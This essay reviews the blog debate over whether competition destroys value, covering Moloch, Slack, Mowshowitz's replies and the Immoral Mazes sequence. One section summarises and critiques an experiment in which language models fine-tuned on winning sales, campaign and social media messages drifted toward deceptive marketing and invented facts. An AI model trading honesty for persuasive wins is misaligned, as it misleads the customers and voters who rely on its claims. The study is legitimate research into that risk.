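# Does competition destroy everything we value? "Slack", "Moloch Hasn't Won" and the Immoral Mazes sequence

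## What "Meditations on Moloch" and "Slack" claim

Since 2014 a group of bloggers has argued over whether competition forces everyone to give up whatever does not help them win, and in the long run leaves nothing worth having. Economists usually view competition more favorably, because a firm that has to win customers has to offer them something they want. The bloggers' argument started with *Meditations on Moloch*, a very long post by the American psychiatrist Scott Alexander on the blog Slate Star Codex. Much of the later discussion took place on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. In 2017 Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger in the group, wrote a short post called "Slack" about what people lose when competition intensifies. He later disputed how often competition gets that intense.

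Alexander took the name Moloch from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, in which the biblical god of child sacrifice is to blame for prisons, armies and smokestacks. In "Meditations on Moloch", the name stands for competition that pushes everyone to sacrifice things they value, though all would be better off if none did. This can happen even if nobody wants the result. Alexander imagines a country with two rules: every citizen must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and all citizens must unite to kill anyone who breaks a rule, criticizes one or fails to enforce one. Everyone hates the rules but goes along with them because everyone else will.

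### Fourteen examples and the principle behind them

Alexander admits that this country is contrived, so he goes on to fourteen cases that are more familiar, which he calls multipolar traps. In a multipolar trap, each competitor gains by sacrificing a shared value, and no one can stop this alone. In one case, the first rats to reach an island find plenty of food and spend their spare time on art. A few generations later the island is full, and some rats in each generation starve. A sect that gives up art to look for food loses slightly fewer members than the rest, so its share of the population grows until no rat makes art. Cannibalism would spread in the same way if it gave a sect an edge.

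In the general version, competitors are all trying to get more of some X. An opportunity arises to get more X by giving up something else they care about. Those who take it prosper, and those who refuse fall behind or die out. Once all the survivors have taken it, their relative positions are about the same as before, but the thing they gave up is gone. Then the next opportunity arises. Alexander finds this pattern in countries that arm because their neighbors do, parents who both take jobs to outbid other parents for houses near good schools, states that cut taxes to lure businesses, the spread of farming, and cancer.

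In the last four cases (education, science, corporate subsidies and the US Congress), competition is too weak to ruin anybody, but it still stops people from fixing a practice most of them dislike. For instance, no single scientist gains by adopting stricter statistics, because stricter methods produce fewer striking results. A LessWrong commenter thought Alexander gave up on the science case too early, arguing that scientists can praise colleagues who are a little stricter than average and criticize those who are laxer, while losing almost nothing themselves. The commenter expected this to raise the standard gradually without a collective agreement.

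Alexander works out one case in numbers, a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but its waste costs every farm on the lake, itself included, $1 a month. A filter that stops one farm's waste costs $300 a month to run. If *n* farms run without filters, a farm without one earns 1,000 − *n* dollars a month and a farm with one earns 700 − *n*.

| Farms without a filter | A farm with a filter earns | A farm without a filter earns |
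|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – |
| 1 | $699 | $999 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 |

An owner who switches the filter off saves $300 and loses $1 to the extra waste, a gain of $299 whatever the other owners do. The other 999 farms lose $1 each. If every owner follows this correct reasoning, they all earn nothing. Once more than 300 farms have stopped filtering, even the polluters earn less than the $700 they earned when everyone filtered.

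In Alexander's story the owners then sign a pact, one of them cheats, and cooperation unravels again. Under his numbers, partial cooperation can be better than none. If *k* farms filter while the rest pollute, each member of the group earns *k* − 300 dollars, so members of any group larger than 300 earn more than the zero that everyone gets without a pact. In a group of 500, each member would earn $200. But each outsider would earn $500, and a member could gain $299 by leaving, which is why Alexander wants somebody with the power to punish leavers.

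The fish farms harm each other by polluting the water they share, not by taking each other's customers, and a farm that keeps its filter on stays profitable until 700 others have switched theirs off. Alexander's garment maker, by contrast, would like to pay its workers more but would lose business to cheaper rivals if it raised prices to cover the wages. Competition removes firms that refuse to keep wages low, as it does with the rats. How thoroughly it removes them depends on how close the market is to perfect competition.

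Economists call that ideal perfect competition. It has many sellers of identical goods, free entry and exit, and full information, so price equals marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit). Free entry matters most for Alexander's argument. When sellers earn economic profit, meaning more than their labor and capital would earn in their best alternative use, newcomers enter and push the price down until that profit disappears. Sellers with zero economic profit can still earn a living. A shopkeeper who makes $60,000 a year after expenses, and could have made the same elsewhere, has an economic profit of zero.

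Producer surplus, by contrast, is the difference between what sellers receive and the least they would have accepted. Suppose wheat sells for $10 a bushel because that is what it costs to grow on the worst land in use. A farmer who owns better land and would have sold for $6 gets $4 of surplus on each bushel. That farmer keeps the surplus even under perfect competition, while the grower on the worst land earns no more than other work would pay.

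### Why it hasn't happened yet

Most people do not live like the rats on the full island, and Alexander gives four reasons.

The first is excess resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the animals that find it have plenty to eat until they or their rivals multiply enough to finish it. Alexander thinks modern people are living in a similar period of plenty. The second is physical limits. An owner who starves slaves gets less work out of them. Alexander cites the historian John Moes, who argued that ancient slaveholders often paid wages and sold slaves their freedom because whipping people can't make them do skilled work well. Biology also limits how fast any group can breed.

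Third, much modern competition happens to reward good things. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia has to please American drinkers and attract Ethiopian pickers, and politicians have to please voters. Alexander calls this utility maximization and thinks it is fragile. If the plantation finds a pesticide that raises yields but sickens customers who don't know about it, competition sacrifices their health, and if a baby boom leaves five workers competing for every job, wages fall. A rare bird whose habitat lies under the coffee bushes never had any protection, since neither the buyers nor the pickers were bargaining on its behalf.

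The fourth restraint is coordination, which for Alexander means agreements plus some way to enforce them. Governments, guilds, religions and students who shun cheaters all provide both. But the people who run these institutions are competing too, for votes and promotions. Alexander tentatively considers monarchy, which he suggests is the one system whose ruler has already won every competition. Commenters on LessWrong objected that no real monarch is in that position, because a ruler has to keep generals and officials loyal or lose the throne, and paying for their loyalty can become another race to the bottom.

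"Meditations on Moloch" predicts that technology will make these traps worse, because a trap needs an opportunity to trade something away and inventions create such opportunities. Stimulants and tracking devices would loosen the physical limits on how hard an owner can drive a slave. Minds that run on computers could copy themselves in moments, and the copies would use up the spare resources. Robots that work better and cheaper than people would break the third restraint, because employers would no longer have to attract workers, and people without wages make poor customers. Alexander expects democracy to weaken too, because better propaganda lets politicians win votes without serving voters.

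Alexander argues all this through scenarios and doesn't estimate how soon any of the restraints would fail. One of his examples also counts against his argument. Quiverfull, a Christian movement that favors very large families, calculated that it could grow from 2 percent of the population to half in three generations if its members had eight children per couple and everyone else had two. But according to an article from the movement, 80 percent of very religious children leave the church as adults. At that rate, a couple with eight children raises only 1.6 adult adherents on average, and the movement shrinks. Alexander recognizes this but takes only limited comfort from it, because ideas also compete, and the ones that spread best need not be true or good for anyone.

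Coordination is the exception, because technology might improve it, but Alexander doesn't expect it to be enough. It works only while the coordinators hold more than half of the power, and a machine much more intelligent than people would hold nearly all of it. He sees two likely endings. In one, a superintelligence turns everything into some worthless object such as paper clips. In the other, which he takes from the economist Robin Hanson, emulated human minds compete and edit themselves until they no longer want art or love. Drawing on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he adds that they might edit out consciousness too.

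He thinks a well-run society can't wall itself off from this, because rivals outside will still bring armies, diseases and cheaper goods. So he wants a "gardener" over the whole universe, a superintelligence that shares human values and is so far ahead of everyone else that it can permanently suppress all competition, including for its own position. It would not have the monarch's problem with generals. The outcome would then depend on whether its values were the right ones, and he grants elsewhere in the essay that central control brings the risk of a Stalin.

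The essay closes with another god, Elua, borrowed from a series of fantasy novels. Elua represents the opposing force, human values such as art, love and community. Elua looks weak beside the other gods but has survived so far, and Alexander writes that "No one knows exactly how." He has already given four reasons why human values survive, so this remark suggests that he didn't find those reasons quite sufficient.

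### What Mowshowitz means by Slack

Mowshowitz's post is short and, by its own description, intentionally abstract. It defines Slack, capitalized to set it apart from the ordinary word, as "The absence of binding constraints on behavior." The closest term comes from project management, where a task's slack is how late it can run without delaying the next task or the whole project. If a painter needs two days and an electrician four, and the furniture can't go in until both have finished, the painter has two days of slack and the electrician has none.

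Someone with Slack can recover from a mistake, turn down a bad deal and wait for a better one, try things that may fail, plan years ahead, or do something just because it's fun. Mowshowitz adds that people with Slack can act morally. They can be honest, stand by their friends and punish wrongdoers. These are much the same goods that Alexander's rats give up. One commenter described Slack as any resource a person could sacrifice to Moloch for an advantage.

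Mowshowitz is angriest about the phrase "You Can Afford It." A person who says it is asking someone else to ignore a constraint because it doesn't bind yet, but it soon will if people keep agreeing. The pressure also leads people to hide spare money or spend it fast when they would have to share all of it, and to look busy when anyone with free time gets extra work. Mowshowitz advises asking whether a thing is worth it, and considering whether you can afford it only as a way to rule things out.

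He writes that things get worse when other people treat having Slack as a betrayal. His example is Maya Millennial, a character from an essay by the blogger Venkatesh Rao. Maya devotes her life to looking like the successful person she hopes to become, so she posts every outing online and spends all her money on her image. She has to show that she has no Slack, because the people whose approval she needs would take a free evening as a sign that she lacks dedication, now or later. If everyone in Maya's position does this, nobody gets ahead by it, which makes her a fairly clear example of Alexander's trap. Some readers doubted that people like her are common, and one wrote that Maya resembled nobody they knew.

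### Freedom, spare resources or a flat landscape

Several commenters had trouble with the definition. One said it made Slack sound like a synonym for freedom, in which case the post would have added nothing. The same commenter proposed that Slack means keeping some resource spare, such as time, money or goodwill, to use when an opportunity comes up. Mowshowitz agreed that his wording could be improved. He thought "freedom provided by having spare resources" was a decent second attempt but hoped for something better.

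A later LessWrong post, *Another Look at Slack*, defends the original wording and condenses an article from a philosophy journal. It starts from the quip that the law forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges. The law constrains the rich but doesn't bind them, since they were going to sleep at home anyway. They have no more legal freedom than the poor in this respect, but they have much more Slack. A person can escape a binding constraint if somebody removes it, if they acquire resources that cushion it, or if they find a way around it. Only removing the constraint straightforwardly adds freedom.

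The same argument counts against defining Slack as spare resources. More of a resource adds Slack only if it eases the constraint that binds, so an extra thousand dollars may do little for a nurse who can't get a day off. *Another Look at Slack* also points out that removing a constraint can leave people with less Slack, because they may then have to compete over things the constraint had kept out of competition. Alexander's two-income families are a good example, since no family could use a second salary to bid for a house while custom kept one parent at home.

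Another commenter offered a more mathematical definition of Slack as a small gradient of the cost function near the optimum. A person has Slack in this sense when moving somewhat away from the best choice makes things only a little worse. The definition can also include the idea of spare resources. Suppose that straying a distance *x* from the best choice causes a loss of *cx*²/2, where *c* measures how steeply the penalty rises, and that a person can absorb a loss of at most *L*. They can then stray up to √(2*L*/*c*) in either direction. Bigger reserves raise *L* and a more forgiving environment lowers *c*, and either change gives the person more options. The grower on the worst land under perfect competition has no economic profit, so *L* is zero, and any lasting departure from the cheapest method makes some other occupation a better choice. This definition covers little of the moral and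 social side of Mowshowitz's post, but it shows why Slack depends on the competition around a person as well as on what they own.

One commenter also objected that Slack isn't always good for people. They reported being productive and happy when busy and tightly scheduled, and neither when given room, and mentioned Parkinson's law, the observation that work expands to fill the time available. Mowshowitz does allow that spending all of one's Slack can be right for a while, such as when escaping an oncoming truck, but that doesn't really answer someone who likes being busy. A better reply might be that a person who chooses a strict schedule, and could drop it next month, has more Slack than they appear to.

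### Is 60 percent the right load?

A commenter who works with distributed systems, which are software whose parts run separately and exchange information, made the most specific claim in the discussion. They said that all such systems get the most done at roughly 60 percent of their maximum load, and that the same is true of assembly lines and almost anything else with many connected parts. Another reader had been living at about 60 percent of capacity for a year and found it generally good, though they had also run a winter festival at "like 105%" and thought the event was better for it. Others asked for a source. One of them searched and found queueing theory, along with several pages that gave the figure as 80 percent.

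The simplest queueing model has one worker, jobs that arrive at random, and job lengths that vary at random. If ρ is the load, meaning the share of the worker's time that jobs take up, the average wait before a job starts is ρ/(1 − ρ) average job lengths. That is 1.5 job lengths at 60 percent load, 4 at 80 percent, and 19 at 95 percent. So the commenter was right that a system with no spare capacity gets backed up. But waits grow smoothly with the load, with no sudden change at 60 percent, and the amount of work finished keeps rising up to the limit.

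The best load depends on how much harm waiting does. If the aim is to maximize the value of finished jobs minus the harm from waiting, the best load in this model is 60 percent when finishing a job is worth 5.25 times the harm of keeping one job waiting for one job length, and 80 percent when it is worth 24 times that harm. An emergency room and a tax office should therefore run at quite different loads.

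The wait also depends on how irregular the work is. If every job takes the same time, the average wait halves, and if the jobs also arrive on a perfect schedule, there is no wait until the load passes 100 percent. Another commenter brought up Toyota, which regarded buffers as bad and developed just-in-time production to do without them. A factory that can make its work that predictable needs much less slack than a person whose child may fall ill any morning.

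## Does competition destroy as much as Alexander says?

Alexander's traps are strongest when people pursue only their own gain and competition is fierce enough to ruin anyone who doesn't. The pseudonymous blogger Artir disputed the assumption of selfishness in "Slaying Alexander's Moloch", posted on the site Nintil around the end of 2015. Four years later, Mowshowitz disputed how fierce the competition is.

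### Slightly unselfish people

Artir thinks Alexander's pessimism mostly disappears if people are 95 percent selfish instead of 100 percent. In the country where everyone must take electric shocks, somebody tells the family over dinner that the rule makes no sense. The relatives have a duty to kill the speaker, but they won't, because they hate the rule too and the speaker is family. Each of them talks to a friend, and word spreads until the rule collapses. Some bad customs probably do end this way. The argument is less reassuring about a police state, where every conversation carries a risk. If one listener in a hundred would inform, the chance that a hundred conversations all go unreported is only about 37 percent.

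Artir also argues that true prisoner's dilemmas are rare. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. People who deal with each other repeatedly can retaliate, so even selfish people can benefit from cooperating.

Repetition works much better between two shopkeepers than among the thousand fish farms on Alexander's lake. Suppose all the owners filter their waste until they see someone cheat, and then all stop for good. A cheat earns $999 in the first month and nothing afterwards, while an honest owner earns $700 every month. Honesty pays as long as an owner values a dollar next month at more than about 30 cents today. But one farm's waste costs each neighbor only $1 a month, which nobody would notice, and the punishment falls on 999 honest owners along with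 the cheat.

For the lake, Artir proposes a contract that works like a crowdfunding campaign. It binds nobody until all thousand owners have signed, and a court then fines anyone who stops filtering. An owner can't free ride on the others, because a single refusal cancels the deal and leaves everyone with nothing. But the same rule gives every owner a veto. One owner can refuse to sign unless each of the others pays *P* dollars a month, and end up with 700 + 999*P* dollars a month while they get 700 − *P*. At $100 each, the holdout would earn $100,600. Artir sees the problem and leaves it to the court to decide whether anyone had a right to pollute.

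Artir's argument is closer to Alexander's than the title suggests, because a court provides the enforcement Alexander asked for. But unlike Alexander, Artir prefers enforcement by many small institutions, each suited to its own lake or street, to enforcement by a single authority over everything.

Artir has evidence on some of the other examples. If governments had to compete away their regulations to attract business, he writes, the world would be a giant Hong Kong. He cites Wheeler (2001) as evidence that they don't race to the bottom on air pollution, and Olney (2013) for some signs that they do on employment protection. His argument about cancer is weaker. He objects that cells don't understand incentives and that a rational cell wouldn't kill its own host, but tumors grow because cells that divide faster leave more copies, which requires no understanding. He concedes almost all of the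 education example to Alexander, and much of the science one.

A little unselfishness also wouldn't help Alexander's garment maker, who would already pay higher wages if competition allowed it. Artir replies that competition this intense doesn't exist, and that rivals can stop competing. PayPal and Elon Musk's X.com, for example, merged in 2000 instead of driving each other out of business. Artir defends some cartels for the same reason, although cartels often spare their members from competition at their customers' expense.

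### Fourteen short replies

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019) mainly argues that real competition is weak. He accuses pessimists of treating every competition as perfect, at least over time. If competition were perfect, nobody could refuse a sacrifice that brings an advantage, so everything would have to get worse, and probably soon.

A LessWrong commenter applied this reasoning to a king with five districts and twenty competent managers who trust each other. The king could run each district well with four managers, but he sends ten or fifteen of them to conquer more districts, because otherwise an empire that did so would outcompete him. Mowshowitz answers that real kingdoms don't reliably expand until they break. He answers Alexander's fourteen examples just as briefly.

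| Alexander's example | Mowshowitz's reply |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | People who play it repeatedly often cooperate |
| Dollar auction, where the losing bidder pays too | Such auctions aren't all over the internet |
| Fish farms | Most communities get most people to contribute |
| Rats on a full island | Even very poor people usually have a life outside work |
| Garment maker | Employers often pay more than the minimum wage |
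| Two-income families | Many families spend a reasonable amount on housing |
| Spread of farming | Some foragers survived, and farming turned out well |
| Arms races | Most countries spend a modest share of income on defense |
| Cancer | Most people die of something else |
| States luring businesses | Local governments often pass rules that businesses dislike |
| Education | Now and then a student learns something |
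| Science | Scientists are working together to improve their statistics |
| Corporate subsidies | The handouts are fairly small |
| US Congress | He mostly concedes this one, but can imagine worse |

These replies show that the traps seldom destroy everything of value. Alexander would agree, since he gave four reasons why they haven't yet. Some of the replies are weaker than they seem. A few foragers survived, but farmers took nearly all the good land. Mowshowitz mentions that the United States has long complained about how little its allies spend on defense, and those allies may simply be relying on American protection. He admits that his answer on education is something of a cop-out.

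Mowshowitz has a better point about the proportions of Alexander's essay. Nearly all of it is about Moloch, with a few lines about Elua at the end, although people have kept things they value throughout history, including the long periods when most of them were poor. Mowshowitz doesn't believe luck can explain this for so long, and he wants to know what has been protecting these things.

### The argument from perfect competition

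His next post, *Perfect Competition*, gives the short answer. As an argument in steps, it goes like this:

1. Perfect competition destroys all value except the thing people are competing over.
2. For any goal that anyone can state compactly, losing everything else means losing all value.
3. The world still contains things of value.
4. So competition is imperfect.

Mowshowitz calls the destruction in the first two steps mathematically true. When a reader complained that he hadn't demonstrated it, Mowshowitz said he meant it was true by definition.

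Even if the premises hold, they imply only that competition isn't perfect everywhere, and a single sheltered monastery would be enough to show that. Economists don't claim otherwise. Econlib's *Friedrich Hayek on Industrial Organization, Competition, and Monopoly* quotes Hayek, one of the best-known defenders of markets, who called perfect competition an exceptional case that few markets approach. The argument also doesn't establish how weak competition has to be for value to survive. A market could fall slightly short of perfect competition and still leave its sellers almost no Slack.

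Mowshowitz adds that expecting perfect competition often does the damage before any arrives. He compares it to a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds. Both players will betray each other in the last round, because nothing comes after it. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. A firm that expects a price war in five years might stop training its staff today for much the same reason.

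### Farm stands and butter

*Imperfect Competition* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2019) uses the local farmers' market as its main example of imperfect competition and explains why it fits. Mowshowitz had already chosen the example when he searched Google for a case of perfect competition, and the top result was the local farmers' market.

The cider varies from batch to batch, and shoppers can't tell a good one without tasting it. They have to walk around to see what is on sale, and once there they would rather buy something than go home with nothing. The farmers don't know what people would pay, and they avoid experimenting with prices because they depend on goodwill. A farmer who loves extra sharp cheddar makes it even if another cheese would earn more, and has no boss to object. Some customers pay extra to buy from a person they know. Each of these facts lets a farmer depart from the most profitable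 choice and stay in business, which is roughly what Mowshowitz means by Slack.

Supermarkets come closer to perfect competition, but they don't reach it either. Mowshowitz found identical packages of Kerrygold butter at $3.19 in one New York store, $3.79 in another a block farther west, and about $4.49 in a third two blocks to the south. The most expensive cost 41 percent more than the cheapest. Under perfect competition everyone would buy at $3.19 and the other two prices would disappear. He argues that people choose a store that is close, familiar and has most of what they need, rather than comparing prices on every item. Stores sell a few things cheaply to bring people in and charge more for things whose prices few shoppers check.

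The high price of butter shows that this market is imperfect, but not that the stores have much to spare. A store may need that high price to pay for a low price on something else, and Mowshowitz calls supermarkets a rough business. He also observes that farmers' markets used to be the normal way to buy food and that supermarkets have mostly replaced them, as Alexander would have predicted.

Imperfect competition also protects things that nobody wants to keep. Mowshowitz gives the example of buying a car in the United States, where the law requires sales to go through physical dealerships. He says that salespeople hide information and sometimes lie, and that many customers knowingly give up hundreds or thousands of dollars to get the ordeal over with. Better-informed buyers and easier entry for new sellers would drive out much of this. But he also says that most salespeople dislike pushing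 hard and do it only when they are about to miss a monthly target, so their customers benefit from that Slack too.

### Profit, wages and land

The economics in *Perfect Competition* started a long argument on LessWrong. John Wentworth pointed out that perfect competition removes economic profit but not surplus, so the wheat farmer on good land keeps the extra $4 a bushel. Econlib's *Misunderstanding Economic Profit* (2023) likewise denies that economic theory predicts near-zero profit margins in competitive markets.

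Mowshowitz answered that he knew the difference and had been referring to other things. He revised the post, but it still says that perfect competition destroys all producer surplus, then adds that "more precisely" it sets economic profits to zero and takes away producers' freedom of action. The first claim is wrong, and the second is too strong. The farmer on good land could spend some of that $4 on a gentler way of farming without going bankrupt.

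The post also predicts that wages would fall to bare subsistence, an old idea called the Iron Law of Wages. Wentworth replied that this happens only if people have more children whenever they have money to spare, and for two centuries richer people have mostly had fewer. Wages fall that far when workers are extremely abundant, which perfect competition doesn't require. The same goes for the return on capital. He allowed that the prediction could still come true, because cultures with many children might eventually make up most of humanity.

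Mowshowitz explained that he was describing a whole world under perfect competition, while textbooks describe one market at a time. In such a world every consumer is also a producer, and low prices don't help people who have nothing left to spend. If workers are interchangeable, he argued, only a labor shortage could keep wages up, and he asked where the extra demand for labor would come from. It could come from the workers themselves, since people with decent wages spend them on things other people make. So his conclusion depends on the separate assumption that the supply of workers is unlimited, as Wentworth had said.

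Wei Dai, another LessWrong writer, asked about land. Even if wages fell to subsistence, land would stay scarce and its owners would go on collecting rent, so at least they would have something to enjoy. Mowshowitz replied that land is capital like any other, and that buyers would bid up its price until it yielded no more than other investments. But a higher price doesn't eliminate the rent. A field that rents for $10,000 a year sells for $250,000 if investors expect a 4 percent return and for $1 million if they expect 1 percent, and the owner collects $10,000 either way. Mowshowitz granted that landlords would be very rich and could spend their wealth for at least some time, but said that they would have to be a small group. For competition to eliminate even that group, landlords who spend nothing on themselves would also have to buy out the rest.

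Brendan Long, commenting under *Imperfect Competition*, thought that "value" in these posts meant monopoly rent, the extra income of a seller whom nobody can undercut. His example was the first apple orchard in a world of orange growers. Its owner can charge a lot until other people get the seeds. Then the extra income disappears and everyone else gets cheap apples.

Long interpreted Alexander's garment maker the same way. He argued that even if the workers owned the factory, they couldn't raise their own pay. They would stay only if barriers kept them out of better jobs, which would be a lack of competition, or if nobody in their world produced anything more valuable than cheap clothes. He added that people escaped from conditions like these by becoming more efficient, not by competing less.

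Mowshowitz agreed that the things on his list usually make markets less efficient, but he claimed that inefficiency also allows kinds of value that couldn't exist otherwise. By value he meant what people care about, which isn't the same as profit. He relied on an idea familiar on LessWrong, that human value is fragile because it has many parts and losing even one essential part could ruin the whole. He argued that if competitors push hard enough for any *X*, they will eventually sacrifice a *Y* that people can't do without. He accepted that a reader could reasonably reject this or ask for a proof.

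That answers Long's complaint about the word, since a farmer who gives up income to make a favorite cheese isn't collecting a monopoly rent. But it doesn't answer his point about how people became richer, and it leaves a gap in the second premise. Firms compete over whatever buyers will pay for, not over one compactly defined *X*, and buyers with money to spare will pay for concerts, holidays and honest mechanics. The argument works only if buyers have nothing to spare. That again depends on wages, and Wentworth's objection about wages still stands. Mowshowitz stopped replying at about this point and said that the later posts didn't depend on the outcome.

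A LessWrong reviewer suggested that value could survive even under perfect competition if everyone were rational and predictable. For example, if two coffee sellers each know that the other would copy them in using a poisonous pesticide, neither has a reason to start. The reviewer concedes that one seller who is irrational or has different aims would end the arrangement.

### Does giving up honesty win?

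All of these writers argue from stories and models. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports an experiment that used language models in place of people. El and Zou had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stick to the facts they were given.

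For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated readers, each played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with a different short biography, commented on the messages and picked one. El and Zou then trained the model on the messages that won. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments. Each trained model then competed with the same model before training on 1,024 new items per task, and the larger GPT-4o checked the messages for problems. The table gives the results for the second version. The only problems it includes are deceptive selling in the sales task and invented numbers in the other two.

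| Task and model | Contests won against untrained self | Messages with the problem, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

El and Zou also looked for populist language and encouragement of unsafe behavior. They tested two models on five measures in all, and results got worse in nine of the ten combinations. In the exception, Llama won more often on social media while inventing fewer numbers.

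The relative increases in the abstract sound more dramatic than the figures in the table. The 188.6 percent rise in disinformation is a rise from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of Qwen's posts. One of the posts counted as disinformation reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article had reported at least 78. The abstract also pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training. The version with the 6.3 percent gain raised deceptive marketing by 5.7 percent.

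Training for success therefore usually made these models somewhat less honest, but most of the trained Llama's gain in win rate must have come from something else, perhaps a livelier style. GPT-4o flagged 2.6 percent of its sales pitches as dishonest. An average pitch wins half the time, so even if every flagged pitch had won, they would account for only about 1.3 of the 5.9 percentage points it gained.

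El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models did about as well or better with this audience, and deceptive selling and populism rose again. But invented numbers in campaign statements didn't increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. On social media, the Llama model trained only on winning posts won 55.1 percent of its contests, while the share of its posts with invented numbers fell from 5.9 to 4.4 percent. So winning didn't require giving up honesty, at least at this level of competition.

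They also showed 49 pairs of sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2 percent). This confirms that the simulated customers had roughly realistic tastes. It doesn't test how real customers react to a false claim, because the participants only said which description made them more likely to buy. They never received a falsely described product, such as a watch case made of the wrong material, that they could return or review badly.

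The simulated readers couldn't do any of that either. They made a single choice, with no memory of the seller and no way to check a claim. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalize fabrications. The experiment leaves out reputation and repeated dealing, the restraints that Artir and Mowshowitz rely on most. El and Zou did encounter one of Alexander's restraints by accident, when OpenAI's system rejected their attempt to train one of the company's models on the election task. The system had no comparable rule against training a model to sell things or to collect likes.

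## Why large organizations may consume their managers: the Immoral Mazes sequence

The farmer at Mowshowitz's market can keep making a favorite cheese partly because no boss objects. Middle managers at large companies have bosses, who usually have bosses too, and Mowshowitz thinks these managers do live in something like Alexander's nightmare. He argues this in *Immoral Mazes*, a series of posts from 2019 and 2020 that starts with his arguments about weak competition and runs to about 40,000 words. He uses "immoral maze", or "maze" for short, to mean an organization whose managers advance by internal politics and must give up other goals to do so.

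### What managers told Jackall

Mowshowitz's main source is *Moral Mazes* (1988), for which the sociologist Robert Jackall interviewed managers at large American corporations. Jackall found that managers past a certain rank no longer believed that success depended on what they accomplished. One told him that a vice-president and a general manager hardly differ in ability, since nobody gets that far without being good. People with authority therefore promote whoever they like, usually their own protégés. Calling a manager brilliant could hurt his career, because it suggested that he showed off and threatened his colleagues.

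Managers had to be loyal to their bosses, even though a boss's mistakes could ruin a subordinate. Other managers distrusted anyone who withheld crucial information from a boss, even a boss they thought was a fool. Higher-level managers commonly spent twelve to fourteen hours a day at the office. An executive vice-president at Weft said he could tell within six months who would get ahead. Those people, he said, came in early, left late, made suggestions at meetings and didn't go out for coffee.

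Jackall also followed the career of a man who joined Weft in 1965. He once held three consecutive six-month jobs, two of them running weaving departments in different mills. By 36 he had reached grade 20 of 29, which put him in the top 12 percent of the company's managers. Someone who moves that fast leaves most of the consequences of his decisions to his successors, and Mowshowitz thinks successful managers rely on this.

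Mowshowitz calls the belief that all senior managers are equally able "completely bonkers." But as long as managers believe it, being talented can't protect anyone who wants to keep a life outside work.

### Competing at a loss

Mowshowitz coined the term super-perfect competition for situations like this one. Sellers under perfect competition earn no economic profit, but they can leave. Under super-perfect competition, leaving is costly, so competitors stay in at a loss. In ridesharing, one of his examples, companies paid to enter the market because they expected good profits once there were fewer rivals. When too many companies make that bet, most of them lose, and passengers get cheap rides in the meantime.

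In a maze, managers compete by selling themselves. *Mazes Sequence Summary*, Mowshowitz's own digest of the series, describes too many managers seeking too few promotions, with too little advantage over one another. Managers who hold anything back fail, and so do most of those who give everything. In his view, even the few who become chief executive find that the job doesn't make them happy.

### How layers of management make a maze

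The process begins with the number of levels in the hierarchy. Mowshowitz counts the person at the top as one level and the people who do the basic work as another.

| Levels | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2 | The boss deals directly with the workers |
| 3 | Middle managers appear, but each deals with both the boss and the workers |
| 4 | Some middle managers supervise other middle managers |
| 5 | Some managers deal directly with neither the boss nor the workers |
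| 6 | Some of those isolated managers supervise others |

Managers in the middle of a tall hierarchy rarely see a customer or handle a product. Profits rise and fall for many reasons, so it is hard to tell which manager deserves the credit. Their superiors, who know even less about the daily work, have to judge them by other signs, and visible devotion is the easiest to recognize. A manager who leaves early for choir practice loses working time and also shows colleagues that he or she cares about something besides getting ahead. Ambitious people don't want such an unreliable ally.

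So managers have to give up Slack where others can see it, much as Maya Millennial does online. Mowshowitz claims that they eventually choose their friends, hobbies, church, politics and even spouse to help their careers, and come to regard this as admirable. Once they can promote people, they choose others who have done the same, so the next generation has to sacrifice at least as much.

He doesn't think ambition explains all of it. He believes in a mindset, especially common among the powerful, in which people instinctively oppose everything of value without calculating whether they gain from it. He calls this Moloch's Army. Early in the series he said he hadn't yet justified this claim, and at the end he said he still couldn't explain it without sounding crazy. Two years later he still hadn't published the post explaining it. The rest of the mechanism he describes doesn't depend on Moloch's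 Army, because ambition already gives a manager enough reason to look devoted.

Mowshowitz would be very wary of any organization with four levels, and he would assume that one with many more was a maze until he saw proof otherwise. Many employers have four or more levels. If every manager supervises six people, an organization of 259 people has four levels and one of 1,555 has five. Mowshowitz originally wrote that one of Jackall's companies had at least 25 levels of management. A commenter replied that this was implausible, because the number of people grows exponentially with the number of levels. Even with two subordinates per manager, 25 levels would require more than 33 million employees. Jackall had been counting pay grades, and Mowshowitz corrected the post.

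### Signs, growth and collapse

Besides counting levels, Mowshowitz advises asking whether people have skin in the game, meaning they personally gain or lose by the results. Other good signs are bosses who care about the work for its own sake, rewards for excellence, and some remaining Slack. It is a bad sign if people describe their job mainly as working for a particular person, or seem to be putting on a show of work instead of doing it. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he similarly contrasted trying to accomplish something with trying to get credit for the attempt.

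Mowshowitz at first treated bosses who care about the work as proof of safety. A reader objected that friends at large charities had passionate colleagues but still saw plenty of office politics, and he agreed that he had probably put it too strongly. He also checked his signs against his own past jobs and found they fit. Several of those employers had added a layer of management, and each time he noticed more maze-like behavior, even at a company he was running. But companies usually add layers because they are growing, and growth changes many other things too.

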